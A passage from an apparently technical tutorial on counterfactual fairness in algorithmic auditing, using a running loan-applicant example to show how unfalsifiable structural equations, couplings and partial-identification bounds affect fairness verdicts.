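If U₁ and U₂ are equally easy to change, r = 1 and the answer is 3.5. If U₁ is three times as variable as U₂, the answer is 3.75. The answer approaches 3 as r goes to zero and 4 as r grows. The user can also choose a conditional that replaces the actual background with a new one drawn from the population. Z then averages 4.5, as it did earlier among all cases in which Y is 3.

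Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest some reasonable requirements. For instance, the most likely alternative to any background should be that background itself, and moving from one background to another should be as easy as moving back. But every positive value of r in the formula meets both, so they still allow any average between 3 and 4.

Liu and colleagues replace the conditional with a rule of minimal change. Among all backgrounds that satisfy the supposition, they choose the one nearest to the actual background. If the evidence leaves the actual background uncertain, they move a whole distribution as short a distance as possible. Here the nearest combination is U₁ = 1.5 and U₂ = 1.5, so Z = 3.5. The result depends on how we measure distance. If a one-point change in U₁ counts as twice as far as a one-point change in U₂, the nearest combination is U₁ = 1.2 and U₂ = 1.8, so Z = 3.2. When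 one background variable represents money and another represents years of schooling, there is no natural way to compare the size of a change in one with the size of a change in the other. Liu and colleagues call their rule a modelling choice and say that it suits questions about the smallest revision of the actual background.

de Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, separate two decisions that the conditional combines. The user first chooses a scope, the set of background variables that may change, and then decides how likely the possible changes are. Everything outside the scope keeps its actual value. This is how different scopes affect the example:

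| Background variables that may change | Answer for Z if Y had been 3 |
|---|---|
| U₂ only | 3 |
| U₁ only | 4 |
| U₁ and U₂ | Depends on how likely we consider each change |
| U₃ only | None, because Y can't become 3 |

If the scope includes only U₁ or only U₂, there is just one way to make Y equal 3, so the answer no longer depends on a similarity measure. If it includes both, the answer does depend on the measure, and de Aguas and Jullum note that observational data do not generally determine how to pair an actual background with a counterfactual one. When no single measure is clearly defensible, they recommend varying it to see how much the answer changes.

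Halpern and Pass reach a similar result without a special mechanism for backtracking. They start from an ordering of worlds in which the background may change, and rule out backtracking by adding "and the background is as it actually was" to the supposition. Adding only part of the background allows some backtracking, so on their account, deciding whether to backtrack is another case of deciding which facts to hold fixed.

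For our loan applicant, the scope also shows what a *ceteris paribus* comparison requires. Suppose she had belonged to group 1 and still scored 0.6. An intervention can produce this combination by overriding the equation for the score, X = A + U. If we keep the equation, her background has to fall from 0.6 to −0.4. If we also hold her background fixed, the combination is impossible, because a member of group 1 with her background would have scored 1.6.

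## Choosing structural equations that data cannot decide between

After deciding what a different group means and what to hold fixed, an auditor still needs an equation to compute the counterfactual score. We got our applicant's 1.6 by assuming X = A + U. Kusner and colleagues admit that such equations are "in general unfalsifiable", even with experimental data on every variable. An auditor could collect every score on file and run every possible experiment on group membership, and still find several equations that fit the data perfectly but give this applicant different counterfactual scores.

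### Three layers of causal questions

Pearl sorts causal questions into three layers: observational, interventional and counterfactual. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (De Lara, 2025) illustrates each layer with an aspirin example, and each example has a counterpart for our lender.

| Layer | Aspirin | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Observational | How many of the people who take aspirin recover? | How many members of group 1 score above 1? |
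| Interventional | How many patients would recover if we gave them aspirin? | How many applicants would score above 1 if we put them all in group 1? |
| Counterfactual | Alice took no aspirin. Would she have recovered if she had? | This member of group 0 scored 0.6. What would she have scored in group 1? |

If we knew the full structural causal model, we could answer all of these questions. Yang and Bareinboim do so in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* for a small model of how diet affects body mass index and cholesterol. Its three binary background variables define eight kinds of people, and its equations give every actual and counterfactual value for each kind. But usually we have data and no equations, and must reason from the lower layers to the higher ones. Records of aspirin use don't show whether aspirin works, because people who take it may have worse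 headaches to begin with. A randomised trial can show that aspirin works on average, but not that it would have worked for Alice.

In 2022 Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved a general version of this, the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every structural causal model, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions on the next layer open. The exceptions have measure zero, so a model picked at random has probability zero of being one. In practice, as Yang and Bareinboim say, we need some knowledge from a layer or a higher one to answer a question on that layer. That knowledge can be an assumption. For example, if we assume that nothing influences both who takes aspirin and who recovers, we can get the same answer from ordinary records as from a trial.

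Counterfactual fairness belongs to the top layer of the causal hierarchy, so an auditor who has only records and experiments on groups has to add an assumption about individuals.

### Another equation for the same scores

As before, let U follow a standard normal distribution and be independent of group membership A. We can replace the additive model, X = A + U, with a mirrored model:

X = A + (1 − 2A)U

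In group 0 this gives X = U, and in group 1 it gives X = 1 − U. The standard normal distribution is symmetric around zero, so −U has the same distribution as U, and scores in group 1 still average 1 with the same spread as before. The lender's records would look the same under either equation. Any experiment that assigned people to groups would also give the same results, because putting everyone in group 1 would produce the same bell curve centred on 1 under either equation.

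The models differ in how changing a person's group would affect their score. In the additive model, a background that helps someone in one group helps them equally in the other. In the mirrored model, a background that raises a person's score in group 0 lowers it in group 1. This could arise in practice if assessors rewarded a forceful manner in members of one group and penalised it in members of the other.

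For our applicant, who belongs to group 0 and has a score of 0.6, abduction again gives U = 0.6. When we set A to 1, her score becomes 1 − 0.6 = 0.4.

| Rule | Actual decision | Additive model: she would have scored 1.6 | Mirrored model: she would have scored 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind: accept if X > 1 | Reject | Accept, so the rule fails | Reject, so the rule passes |
| Adjusted: accept if X − A > 0 | Accept | Accept, so the rule passes | Reject, so the rule fails |

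Both verdicts have reversed. The rules disagree about the real applicant but always agree about the imagined one, because both accept a member of group 1 only if her score is above 1. Exactly one of the rules therefore passes for her, whatever score she would have had in group 1, and the choice of equation determines which.

The change is just as large across all applicants. The table below gives the share of applicants who would have received a different decision in the other group. It also includes the reversed rule from earlier, which accepts members of group 0 with scores above 0 and members of group 1 with scores below 1.

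| Rule | Additive model | Mirrored model |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | About 34% | About 66% |
| Adjusted | 0% | 100% |
| Reversed | 100% | 0% |

Under the mirrored model, the reversed rule is counterfactually fair and the adjusted rule is as unfair as a rule can be, even though the reversed rule seemed clearly unfair under the additive model.

### Three answers for one patient

The two models differ only in their coupling, the rule that pairs each person's actual features with those they would have had in the other group. The additive model pairs the highest scores in one group with the highest in the other, while the mirrored model pairs the highest with the lowest. Many other couplings fit the same data.

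De Lara shows the range with an imaginary drug trial. The trial gives each patient a random dose t between 0 and 10. Health outcomes at that dose follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean

m(t) = 10 sin(πt/14).

The mean is about 7.8 at dose 4 and 9.7 at dose 6, so raising the dose from 4 to 6 improves health by about 1.9 points on average. Alice received dose 4 and had an outcome of 5, which is well below average. De Lara describes three models that fit the trial exactly, and they give different answers about how she would have done at dose 6:

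| Coupling | What it assumes | Alice's outcome at dose 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-preserving | Each patient has the same rank at both doses | 6.9 |
| Rank-reversing | The patients who do best at dose 4 would do worst at dose 6 | 12.6 |
| Random | Outcomes at the two doses have a correlation of about 0.61 | Uncertain, with a mean of 8.0 and a standard deviation of 0.8 |

The higher dose helps every patient by 1.9 points under the rank-preserving coupling, but under the rank-reversing one it would leave about 17 percent of patients worse off, namely those who do best at dose 4. A doctor can't learn from this trial whether the higher dose harms anyone, however many patients it enrols.

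De Lara also points out that a very common kind of equation makes this choice implicitly. If an outcome equals some function of its causes plus an error term, each patient keeps the same error at every dose, so the ranks stay the same. An analyst may add the error term merely for convenience, but doing so fixes every counterfactual in the model. The remainders in the law school study depend on this choice. To use them as fair inputs, Kusner and colleagues had to assume that a student would have had the same remainder as a member of another race, which no record of exam scores can confirm.

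### Separating the testable part from the chosen part

Changing the coupling by editing an equation is awkward. If we double m(t) in the trial, for instance, the average outcomes change and no longer fit the data, but the patients keep their ranks, so the coupling is the same as before. De Lara therefore proposes building the model in a way that keeps the two apart. For our lender, the method goes as follows:

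1. For each group a, find the increasing function that turns a standard normal variable into that group's distribution of scores. Here it is simply a + e, where e is the standard normal value. We can estimate this function from data.
2. Give each person two standard normal values, E₀ for group 0 and E₁ for group 1, and choose how they are related.
3. Combine the two steps. The person's score is X₀ = E₀ in group 0 and X₁ = 1 + E₁ in group 1.

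Setting E₁ = E₀ gives the additive model, and setting E₁ = −E₀ gives the mirrored model. We can also give E₀ and E₁ any correlation ρ between −1 and 1. None of these choices affects the distribution of scores in either group, so we can change the coupling without refitting the model.

An audit report in this form would show readers which part the evidence supports and which part the auditor chose. It wouldn't make that choice any better founded, and De Lara calls the choice "arbitrary and unfalsifiable". The method also takes the causal graph as given and assumes that no hidden factor influences two of the observed variables. If either assumption is wrong, the supposedly testable part may be wrong too. When the graph has several variables, the auditor can pair whole records only in ways that respect the independences the graph implies.

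The statistician Philip Dawid argued in 2000 that counterfactuals of this kind are metaphysical and that causal analysis should stop at the interventional layer, which would avoid the choice between structural equations. De Lara replies that we need these counterfactuals to define concepts such as harm, credit and fairness to an individual. An auditor who followed Dawid's advice could still compare groups, but would have to give up counterfactual questions about individual applicants.

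### Couplings from optimal transport

Another way to choose a coupling is to use optimal transport, which turns one distribution into another while minimizing a total penalty based on how far each point moves. *FlipTest*, a 2020 method by Emily Black and colleagues, uses it to test classifiers for unfairness. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* (2025) relates such pairings to counterfactuals by treating the point to which the transport map sends each person as that person's imagined counterpart.

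Suppose we use optimal transport to choose the model with the smallest average squared change in a person's score. In the additive model everyone moves by one point, so the average is 1. It is 3 if E₀ and E₁ are independent, and 5 in the mirrored model. Optimal transport therefore selects the additive model. De Lara notes that for a single continuous feature with finite variance, the pairing that minimizes average squared distance always preserves ranks, as the additive model does.

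With this method, the auditor needs only the distributions of the two groups and doesn't have to write an equation. It has the same appeal as Lewis's closest worlds, because it changes people as little as the group data permit. But a small total change is not evidence that people would have changed so little. If assessors penalise a forceful manner in group 1, the coupling with the smallest total change is wrong. *What is a good matching of probability measures?* does not claim otherwise, and describes evaluating counterfactuals as a matter of "conviction" and "choices".

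With several features, the method also needs a rate for weighing differences in one feature against differences in another. Preserving ranks has no obvious meaning for a combination such as exam score and income, and the pairing that minimizes the total distance can change if $1,000 of income counts as two exam points instead of one. Someone has to choose that rate, because the data on the groups don't determine it.

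### Whether counterfactual fairness is just demographic parity

If data can't settle the coupling, can they test anything in counterfactual fairness beyond equal acceptance rates? Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the two criteria are essentially equivalent. Ricardo Silva, one of the four people who proposed counterfactual fairness in 2017, denies this in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024).

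They agree that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity in the simplest case, where the background variables are independent of the protected attribute. Averaging the definition of counterfactual fairness over everyone in group 0 shows that a counterfactually fair predictor accepts group 0 at the same rate as it would accept the same people if they belonged to group 1. Since both groups have the same mix of backgrounds, this is also the rate at which it accepts group 1, so the two groups' acceptance rates are equal. For the Berkeley admissions, Bhadane and colleagues conclude that, without hidden common causes, a valid test of demographic parity is also a valid test of counterfactual fairness.

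This gives an auditor a test that doesn't require choosing an equation. The blind rule accepts far more of group 1 than of group 0, so it must fail for some applicants under every coupling, even though it passes for our applicant under the mirrored model.

Silva adds that the implication needn't hold for path-specific versions of the criterion, or when the predictor uses features that vary with the protected attribute but aren't caused by it. For example, a lender that uses the race of an applicant's mother can satisfy the 2017 definition while accepting racial groups at very different rates.

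The real disagreement is about the other direction. Rosenblatt and Witter claim that anyone can trivially modify a predictor that satisfies demographic parity so that it becomes counterfactually fair. Their proof takes the predictor's own output and declares it to be the background variable:

u = Ŷ′(x, a)

The modified predictor then returns u. Parity guarantees that u is independent of the protected attribute, and the predictor's output depends only on u, so changing the attribute does not change the prediction.

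Silva objects that calling a number a background variable doesn't make it one. The number u summarises a person's actual record. To count as background, it would have to stay the same if the person had belonged to the other group, and the proof gives no reason to think it would. With our adjusted rule, this number is X − A. In the additive model, X − A equals U, which stays the same. In the mirrored model, it equals U if the person is in group 0 and −U if the same person is in group 1, so it changes sign.

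He also gives a counterexample that covers both of these models and everything between them. Let a person's scores in the two groups be jointly normal with correlation ρ, and let the predictor be the score standardised within each group, (X − μ_A)/σ_A. For our lender this is X − A. It satisfies parity for every value of ρ. But given that our applicant scored 0.6 in group 0, her score in group 1 is normal with mean 1 + 0.6ρ and variance 1 − ρ². The chance that the adjusted rule would have accepted her there depends on ρ:

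| Correlation ρ | Chance that the adjusted rule accepts her in group 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 (additive model) | 100% |
| 0.9 | 89% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 (mirrored model) | 0% |

The rule certainly accepts her in group 0. The 2017 definition requires the decision for her to have the same distribution in either group, so the rule satisfies it only if ρ is exactly 1. Nobody can estimate ρ, because each person has a score in only one group. Silva concludes that parity leads to counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions, such as a single error term for both groups. He calls the difference between that model and one with a separate error term for each group "undetectable by experiment".

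Rosenblatt and Witter anticipated part of this. They cite a 2022 result by Nilforoshan and colleagues that a predictor can satisfy parity and still violate counterfactual fairness in a given causal model, and reply that in their own setting only the predictor is given and one may build the model. On that reading, their theorem means that a predictor satisfying parity is counterfactually fair in some model. We can show this with a proper coupling that pairs accepted members of one group with accepted members of the other, and rejected members with rejected ones, which is possible because parity makes the acceptance rates equal. For example, the mirrored model pairs people this way under the reversed rule.

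Silva makes the converse point that an adversary can choose a model that fits the data equally well and in which the same predictor is unfair, unless the predictor is something like a coin toss. So the two results are compatible. But an auditor needs to know about the model that describes the actual applicants, and the existence of a convenient model doesn't help with that. In the simplest case, an auditor can use the records to test only whether the rates are equal. Anything else the criterion requires depends on the coupling.

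This doesn't mean we should replace counterfactual fairness with parity. The adjusted rule and the reversed rule both satisfy parity, although the reversed rule ranks low scorers above high scorers in one group and does the opposite in the other. Rosenblatt and Witter also seem to want more than parity, because they propose an additional requirement that fair predictions preserve the order of people within each group. This requirement excludes the reversed rule without any counterfactual claim. They also show that in some causal models a counterfactually fair predictor violates it.

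Rosenblatt and Witter's experiments with the law school data show that data can test structural equations, but only to a point. The two kinds of fair input that Kusner and colleagues had used, estimated knowledge and the remainders, should both be independent of race and sex. Rosenblatt and Witter compared them across four groups defined by race and sex and found no significant difference in estimated knowledge (p = 0.95), but the remainders of the exam scores differed sharply (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁸). This is good evidence against the equations used to calculate the remainders. Silva replies that the result is evidence about a badly specified model, not about the definition of fairness.

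They then drew 40 Black men at random from the data and ranked them by predicted grades. The knowledge predictor ordered the men very differently from two simple methods that adjust predictions to achieve parity. Rosenblatt and Witter ask how algorithms that are fair by the same definitions can disagree so much about individuals. The algorithms disagree because each is fair relative to a different model. A test of independence can rule out some models, as it did with the remainders, but it can't choose among those that pass.

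### Counterfactuals that experiments can measure

Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) prove in *Counterfactual Realizability* that some counterfactual distributions are realizable, meaning that some sequence of physical actions lets us draw samples from them. Researchers had long assumed that experiments couldn't reach any part of the counterfactual layer. *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (2012) gives the usual reason, that we can't run an experiment where "the same person is both given and not given treatment".

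Their main tool is counterfactual randomization, which changes the value that one process receives without changing the variable itself. For example, an auditor may suspect that an AI system that issues speeding tickets from camera footage penalises red cars. The auditor can edit footage of a blue car so that it looks red to the system, while the car's real colour and speed stay the same. This shows how the system would have treated a red car that was driven exactly as the blue one was. Lending drivers red cars wouldn't isolate the system's bias, because other people on the road may react to a red car and affect its speed.

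In another of their examples, a college screens applications with one model for admission and another for financial aid. The college wants to know whether applicants who pass the admission screening as members of one race, but are refused aid, would also be refused aid as members of another. This question combines the admission decision under one race with the aid decision under another. The college can answer it by sending the same CV to the two models under different names. In simulations, Raghavan and Bareinboim trained 1,000 pairs of models using only ordinary interventional measures of fairness, and nearly half exceeded a 5 percent threshold for discrimination. Models trained on the counterfactual measure almost always stayed below it. The method requires that only the name reveals an applicant's race.

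The limit exists because a person can physically go through each process only once. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that, even with the best possible equipment, a distribution is realizable only if no variable appears under two different conditions among the variables we want to measure and their causes.

| What we want to know about the same person | Realizable in principle? |
|---|---|
| The treatment they would have chosen, and their outcome under another treatment | Yes |
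| The admission decision under one name, and the aid decision under another | Yes |
| Their outcome with a treatment, and their outcome without it | No |
| Their actual group and score, and their score in the other group | No |

Counterfactual fairness requires the last of these whenever a classifier uses features that the protected attribute affects. Under the 2017 definition, we must determine how the classifier would have treated people with a particular actual record if their group had been different. That depends on the score they would have had, so we need the actual and the counterfactual score of the same person. An auditor can run the classifier twice, but can't rerun the schooling and testing that produced the applicant's score.

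We could ignore the actual score and ask only how often the classifier would have accepted members of group 0 if they had belonged to group 1. Experiments could in principle measure this rate, but it is an average over the group. In our lender's case it also equals the acceptance rate of group 1, because the two groups have the same mix of backgrounds, so comparing it with group 0's actual rate only tests demographic parity. The auditor's choice of what to hold fixed affects whether anyone can test the answer. We can observe the result directly if we change only the name and keep the rest of the file the same, but we need a coupling if we let the file change with the group.

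One might still hope to calculate the missing quantity from experiments that we can run. Raghavan and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Identification from Counterfactual Data*, prove that this is impossible in general. Data from observation and experiment, together with a causal graph, determine a counterfactual quantity only if experiments could in principle measure it directly. One of their examples of a quantity beyond this limit is

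P(y_x | x′, y′),

the probability of outcome y under condition x among people who were actually in condition x′ and had outcome y′. If we read the condition as the group and the outcome as the score, this is exactly what we wanted to know about our applicant. Extra experiments can narrow the range of possible answers without reducing it to one. Strictly speaking, the theorem covers variables with finitely many values, so it applies to scores after rounding.

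The question about the applicant is still meaningful. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) distinguishes specifying a counterfactual from measuring it, and any particular equation specifies a score for her in group 1. To narrow the range of possible scores, an auditor has to assume something about the equations. A common choice is monotonicity, which for our lender could mean that belonging to group 1 never lowers anyone's score. *Optimal Experiments for Partial Causal Effect Identification* (2026) uses an assumption of this kind in an example about exercise and diabetes. It sets to zero the probability that someone would have diabetes if physically active but not otherwise, and treats this as an assumption because no trial can measure that probability.

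Monotonicity rules out the mirrored model, in which our applicant's score falls from 0.6 to 0.4, but it doesn't imply the additive model's 1.6. In the additive model, an applicant from group 0 with a score of −0.1 would have scored 0.9 in group 1. Suppose we swap the counterfactual scores of some applicants at 0.6, including ours, with those of an equal number at −0.1. Group 1's distribution stays the same and nobody's score falls, but our applicant would now have scored 0.9, so the blind rule would pass for her after all.

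## Checking whether a verdict holds across models

An auditor who can't find out which structural equation is right can still check whether the choice changes the verdict. The auditor calls a classifier fair or unfair only if that verdict holds in every admissible model. A model is admissible if it fits the data and satisfies the assumptions the auditor is willing to make. If the verdict differs between admissible models, the auditor reports that the question is open.

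Philosophers called supervaluationists treat vague words in a similar way. No exact height separates tall men from other men. On their view, "he is tall" is true if it is true under every acceptable cutoff, false if it is false under all of them, and otherwise neither. A man of two metres counts as tall under every acceptable cutoff, while a man of 1.80 metres may be a borderline case. But "either he is tall or he is not" is true even of the borderline man, because it is true under each cutoff.

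Our loan applicant, a member of group 0 with a score of 0.6, is also a borderline case. The blind rule is fair to her only in the mirrored model, and the adjusted rule is fair to her only in the additive model. But in every model exactly one of the two rules is fair to her, so an auditor can assert this without choosing an equation.

The comparison with vague words is limited because there may be no fact about where "tall" begins, whereas an auditor may well believe that one model of the applicants is correct and that we don't know which. If the auditor is right, there is a correct verdict even when the models disagree, but we don't know what it is.

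### How many decisions could change

Acceptance rates alone put limits on how many people would have received a different decision in the other group. Take a rule that involves no chance, and suppose that group membership is independent of background, so that both groups contain the same mix of people. Let p be the share of group 0 that the rule accepts and q the share of group 1. Because the mix is the same, p is also the share of all applicants whom the rule would accept if everyone belonged to group 0, and q is the share if everyone belonged to group 1. Let t be the share whom it would accept in either group. The other shares follow by subtraction:

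| | Would be accepted in group 1 | Would be rejected in group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Would be accepted in group 0 | t | p − t |
| Would be rejected in group 0 | q − t | 1 − p − q + t |

The decision would change in one direction for p − t of the applicants and in the other for q − t, for a total of p + q − 2t.

The records give p and q but not t. Since no share can be negative, t is at most the smaller of p and q, and at least the larger of 0 and p + q − 1. The largest possible t gives the fewest changes and the smallest possible t gives the most, so:

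|p − q| ≤ share of decisions that would change ≤ min(p + q, 2 − p − q)

For each end of this range, some coupling reaches it, so we can't narrow the range without further assumptions. Here are the results for our lender's two rules and for a made-up lenient rule:

| Rule | Accepts in group 0 | Accepts in group 1 | Decisions that would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 15.9% | 50% | 34% to 66% |
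| Adjusted | 50% | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Lenient | 95% | 97% | 2% to 8% |

The blind rule is unfair to at least 34 percent of applicants under every coupling. The adjusted rule's perfect result in the additive model does not hold across couplings. An auditor who tolerates changes for up to 10 percent of applicants could clear the lenient rule without choosing a coupling.

A low maximum can mislead, though. If a scholarship goes to 1 percent of each group, at most 2 percent of decisions would change, but it is possible that every winner would have lost in the other group.

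An auditor can sometimes narrow the range by using features that group membership doesn't affect. Suppose a rule accepts 10 percent of younger applicants and 90 percent of older ones in both groups, and half of each group is young. The rule accepts 50 percent of each group overall, so the formula gives a range of 0 to 100 percent. Applying the formula to each age band separately shows that at most 20 percent of decisions would change in either band, and therefore overall.

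An assumption about the equations can narrow the range more for one rule than for the other. Suppose that belonging to group 1 never lowers anyone's score. Then the blind rule would accept in group 1 everyone it would accept in group 0, so p − t is zero and exactly 34 percent of decisions would change. For the adjusted rule, the range shrinks only to 0 to 68 percent. Only applicants who would score between 0 and 1 in group 0, about 34 percent of the total, could lose by moving to group 1. Equal acceptance rates require that as many people gain as lose, so up to 68 percent of decisions could change.

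### A third verdict

The same reasoning works for more complicated models if we treat it as an optimisation problem. *A Graphical Criterion for Linear Causal Bounds* (2026) gives the general form. Let V be the observed variables, Q the counterfactual probability we want and 𝒜 the set of models that satisfy our assumptions. The tightest possible bounds are:

min and max of Q in model M, over all M in 𝒜 with P_M(V) = P(V)

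The condition P_M(V) = P(V) means that the model has to reproduce the data.

Wu, Zhang and Wu (2019), in *Counterfactual Fairness: Unidentification, Bound and Algorithm*, brought bounds to counterfactual fairness because observational data don't always determine a single value for it. In the same year, Wu, Zhang and colleagues, in *PC-Fairness*, extended the method to path-specific versions of the criterion. They sort people into types according to how each would respond to every possible combination of causes, as our table sorts applicants into four types. A linear program then finds the shares of the types that make the effect of the protected attribute as large or as small as the data permit. With a tolerance τ, there are three possible verdicts:

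- The classifier is fair if the whole range lies between −τ and τ.
- It is unfair if the whole range lies above τ or below −τ.
- Otherwise, the data don't determine the answer.

Let's apply this test to our lender with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Of the members of group 0 whom the blind rule rejects, it would have accepted between 41 and 59 percent if they had been in group 1, so the verdict is "unfair". Of those it accepts, it would have rejected between 0 and 100 percent, so the data don't determine the answer. For the adjusted rule, the range is 0 to 100 percent among both accepted and rejected applicants. The verdict on the blind rule applies only to the rejected applicants as a group, so we still don't know whether our applicant would have got the loan.

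Later methods require less causal knowledge. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) describes algorithms that need variables with finitely many values and a class of graphs that a program can learn from the data. Rossetto and Antonucci (2026), in *Partial Identification under Causal Orders by Linear Programming*, use no graph, only the causal order that the counterfactual question implies. These methods are harder to dispute because they assume less, but dropping an assumption can only widen the range or leave it the same.

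### Fairness in several models at once

An auditor uses bounds to judge an existing classifier, while a designer can try to build one that is fair in several models. Russell, Kusner and colleagues (2017), the same four people who proposed counterfactual fairness, attempted this in *When Worlds Collide*. They saw three sources of disagreement among experts about the right model: which arrows belong in the graph, how to separate a feature into hidden causes and noise, and which paths should carry the effect of the protected attribute. The last is a dispute about what to hold fixed. For example, a strict meritocrat may insist that the imagined student study as many hours as the real student did.

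Russell and colleagues found that requiring exact fairness across multiple models is too strict. Each deterministic model adds its own constraints, and in the limit only a constant classifier, which gives everyone the same prediction, satisfies all of them.

In the lender example, someone who scores x in group 0 would score 1 + x in group 1 under the additive model and 1 − x under the mirrored model. A rule that is fair in both models must therefore treat scores of 1 + x and 1 − x alike in group 1, and scores of x and −x alike in group 0. One such rule accepts everyone within one point of their group's average, but it is useless to a lender because it rejects the best applicants along with the worst. If we also require that a higher score never hurts an applicant, the only rules that are fair in both models are accepting everyone and rejecting everyone.

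Models with random noise are even more restrictive. If scores in the two groups have a correlation of 0.9, someone who scores 0.6 in group 0 could have any score in group 1. Any deterministic rule that accepts some scores and rejects others then violates the criterion.

They therefore relaxed the definition. Let f be a numerical prediction, such as a predicted grade or a probability of reoffending. The prediction is approximately fair in a model if, given a person's record, it would change by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ:

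P(|f(actual record) − f(counterfactual record)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

To train a predictor, they generate each person's counterfactual record under every model on the list. They then minimise the ordinary prediction error plus a penalty, weighted by λ, that grows as the prediction changes by more than ε. They use the smallest λ for which the condition holds for 95 percent of people in both models.

They tested this on the law school data, using only Black and white students, with the hidden-knowledge model and the error-term model from the original paper. The predictor became less accurate as they lowered ε, so a designer can gradually trade accuracy for fairness.

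Their other test used records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The two models differed in whether the type of crime and earlier offences influence the COMPAS score. With small δ, the fair classifiers were clearly more accurate than a constant one, and they approached the accuracy of an unconstrained classifier as ε increased. But at the most lenient setting, δ was 0.5, which lets a prediction change by more than ε up to half the time.

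The researchers also chose only two of the many admissible models for each test, and a predictor that is fair in those two may be unfair in a third. Silva, who worked on the method, later called it "an early but primitive example" of research on counterfactual questions that can be only partly answered from data.

Russell and colleagues advise against giving each model a probability and averaging over the models, because an averaged prediction may be badly unfair in one model, or even in all of them. They add that a regulator may require proof that the worst violation stays within a limit.

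### Hidden confounding

An auditor can vary a single doubtful assumption continuously instead of listing models one by one. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) does this for the assumption that no hidden factor, called a confounder, influences two of the observed features. In the law school data, for example, an unrecorded factor may have influenced both college grades and exam scores.

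Their procedure compares two models. Model A has no hidden confounding, and a designer uses it to build a predictor. Model B has the same graph but allows the error terms of two features to have a correlation c. The procedure then has five steps:

1. Fit model A and train a predictor on its error terms. This predictor is counterfactually fair if model A is right.
2. Choose a value for c and fit model B to the same data.
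3. Use model B to compute each person's counterfactual features.
4. Recover the error terms from those features with model A's equations, as the designer would, and make a new prediction.
5. Average the squared difference between the old and new predictions. This is the predictor's unfairness if model B is right.

An auditor sets a limit on c, the confounding budget, and looks for the greatest unfairness within it. With two features, unfairness is greatest when c is at the limit. With more features, the correlations may not all be able to reach the limit at once, so Kilbertus and colleagues search for the worst combination by gradient ascent. An auditor can also find the smallest correlation that would make the predictor unacceptably unfair and ask experts whether that much confounding is plausible.

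In the law school data, unfairness rose quickly as c moved away from zero, gradually between about 0.1 and 0.9, and sharply again beyond that. The researchers suspected that a slightly wrong model caused the first jump and numerical instability caused the last. Negative correlations increased unfairness less than positive ones. The pattern was similar in a second test, which used a 2014 survey of staff in the UK's National Health Service to predict health from satisfaction with the job, the manager and the organisation, with race as the protected attribute.

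In both tests, the fair predictor had lower measured unfairness than two ordinary predictors at every level of confounding. This comparison is weaker than it looks because Kilbertus and colleagues scored the ordinary predictors by how far their predictions differed from the fair predictor's, not by how much those predictions would change if a person's race were different.

The analysis also does not vary the coupling. Both models use additive error terms, so people keep their ranks. Our lender has only one feature, so there is no pair of error terms to correlate, and the adjusted rule would pass under any budget.

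We can, however, apply the same backward reasoning to the coupling. Suppose that a person's scores in the two groups are jointly normal with correlation ρ. The share of the adjusted rule's decisions that would change is then arccos(ρ)/π:

| Correlation between a person's two scores | Decisions that would change |
|---|---|
| 1 (additive model) | 0% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% |
| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0 | 50% |
| −1 (mirrored model) | 100% |

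The share stays below 5 percent only if the correlation exceeds about 0.988. An expert who doubts that people's ranks would be almost exactly the same in the other group should not approve the adjusted rule.

*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) derives similar bounds for path-specific effects, so an auditor can also study hidden confounding after declaring some paths fair.

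### Partly known graphs

So far we have mostly assumed that the auditor knows which features the protected attribute affects. Causal discovery programs estimate this from patterns of statistical independence, but several graphs usually imply the same pattern. The result is a graph with arrows on only some connections, because the data don't determine the direction of the others.

*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Wei and colleagues, 2022) uses such a graph to sort features into three kinds. Definite descendants are effects of the protected attribute in every graph that fits, possible descendants are effects in only some of them, and definite non-descendants are effects in none. By the lemma in the 2017 paper, a predictor that uses only definite non-descendants is counterfactually fair in all these graphs. It is also fair under every coupling, because none of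 its inputs would change with the group.

They also prove that if no other variable in the graph causes the protected attribute, there are no possible descendants, so every feature is either definitely affected or definitely unaffected. This condition is often reasonable, as education and salary don't cause a person's sex. But the method assumes no hidden common causes and no selection bias, and data on people who chose to apply for something may well violate both assumptions. The method also doesn't help our lender, whose only feature is a definite descendant.

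Discarding every feature that might be a descendant of the protected attribute can greatly reduce accuracy. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Imperfect Causal Graphs*, Su, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to keep those features and limit the worst violation instead. Their method, CF-ICG, starts from a partly directed graph and a context, which is the set of features that single out a person or subgroup. If no feature in the context could be a descendant of the protected attribute, ordinary data determine the counterfactual probability. If k of them could be, the method calculates the probability for each of the 2ᵏ combinations of possible descendants and takes the highest and lowest values.

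The algorithm has three stages:

1. It finds the variables directly connected to the protected attribute and uses tests of statistical independence to classify every other feature as a definite descendant, definite non-descendant or possible descendant. It doesn't need the rest of the graph.
2. It trains an ordinary classifier on all the features and computes the upper and lower bounds on its unfairness.
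3. It changes some of the predictions at random, with probabilities chosen to minimise errors while keeping both bounds within a tolerance C. The experiments used C = 0.05.

Su and colleagues first tested the bounds on artificial data, where they knew the true effects. The example has 20 variables and four subgroups:

| Subgroup | Range between the bounds | True effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.173 to 0.446 | 0.186 |
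| 2 | −0.098 to 0.188 | −0.055 |
| 3 | −0.023 to 0.232 | 0.211 |
| 4 | −0.102 to 0.197 | 0.146 |

The bounds contain the true effect every time. But an auditor using the test in *PC-Fairness* with a tolerance of 0.05 could reach a verdict only for subgroup 1. For subgroup 3, which has the largest true effect, the auditor could not even determine the effect's direction from the data.

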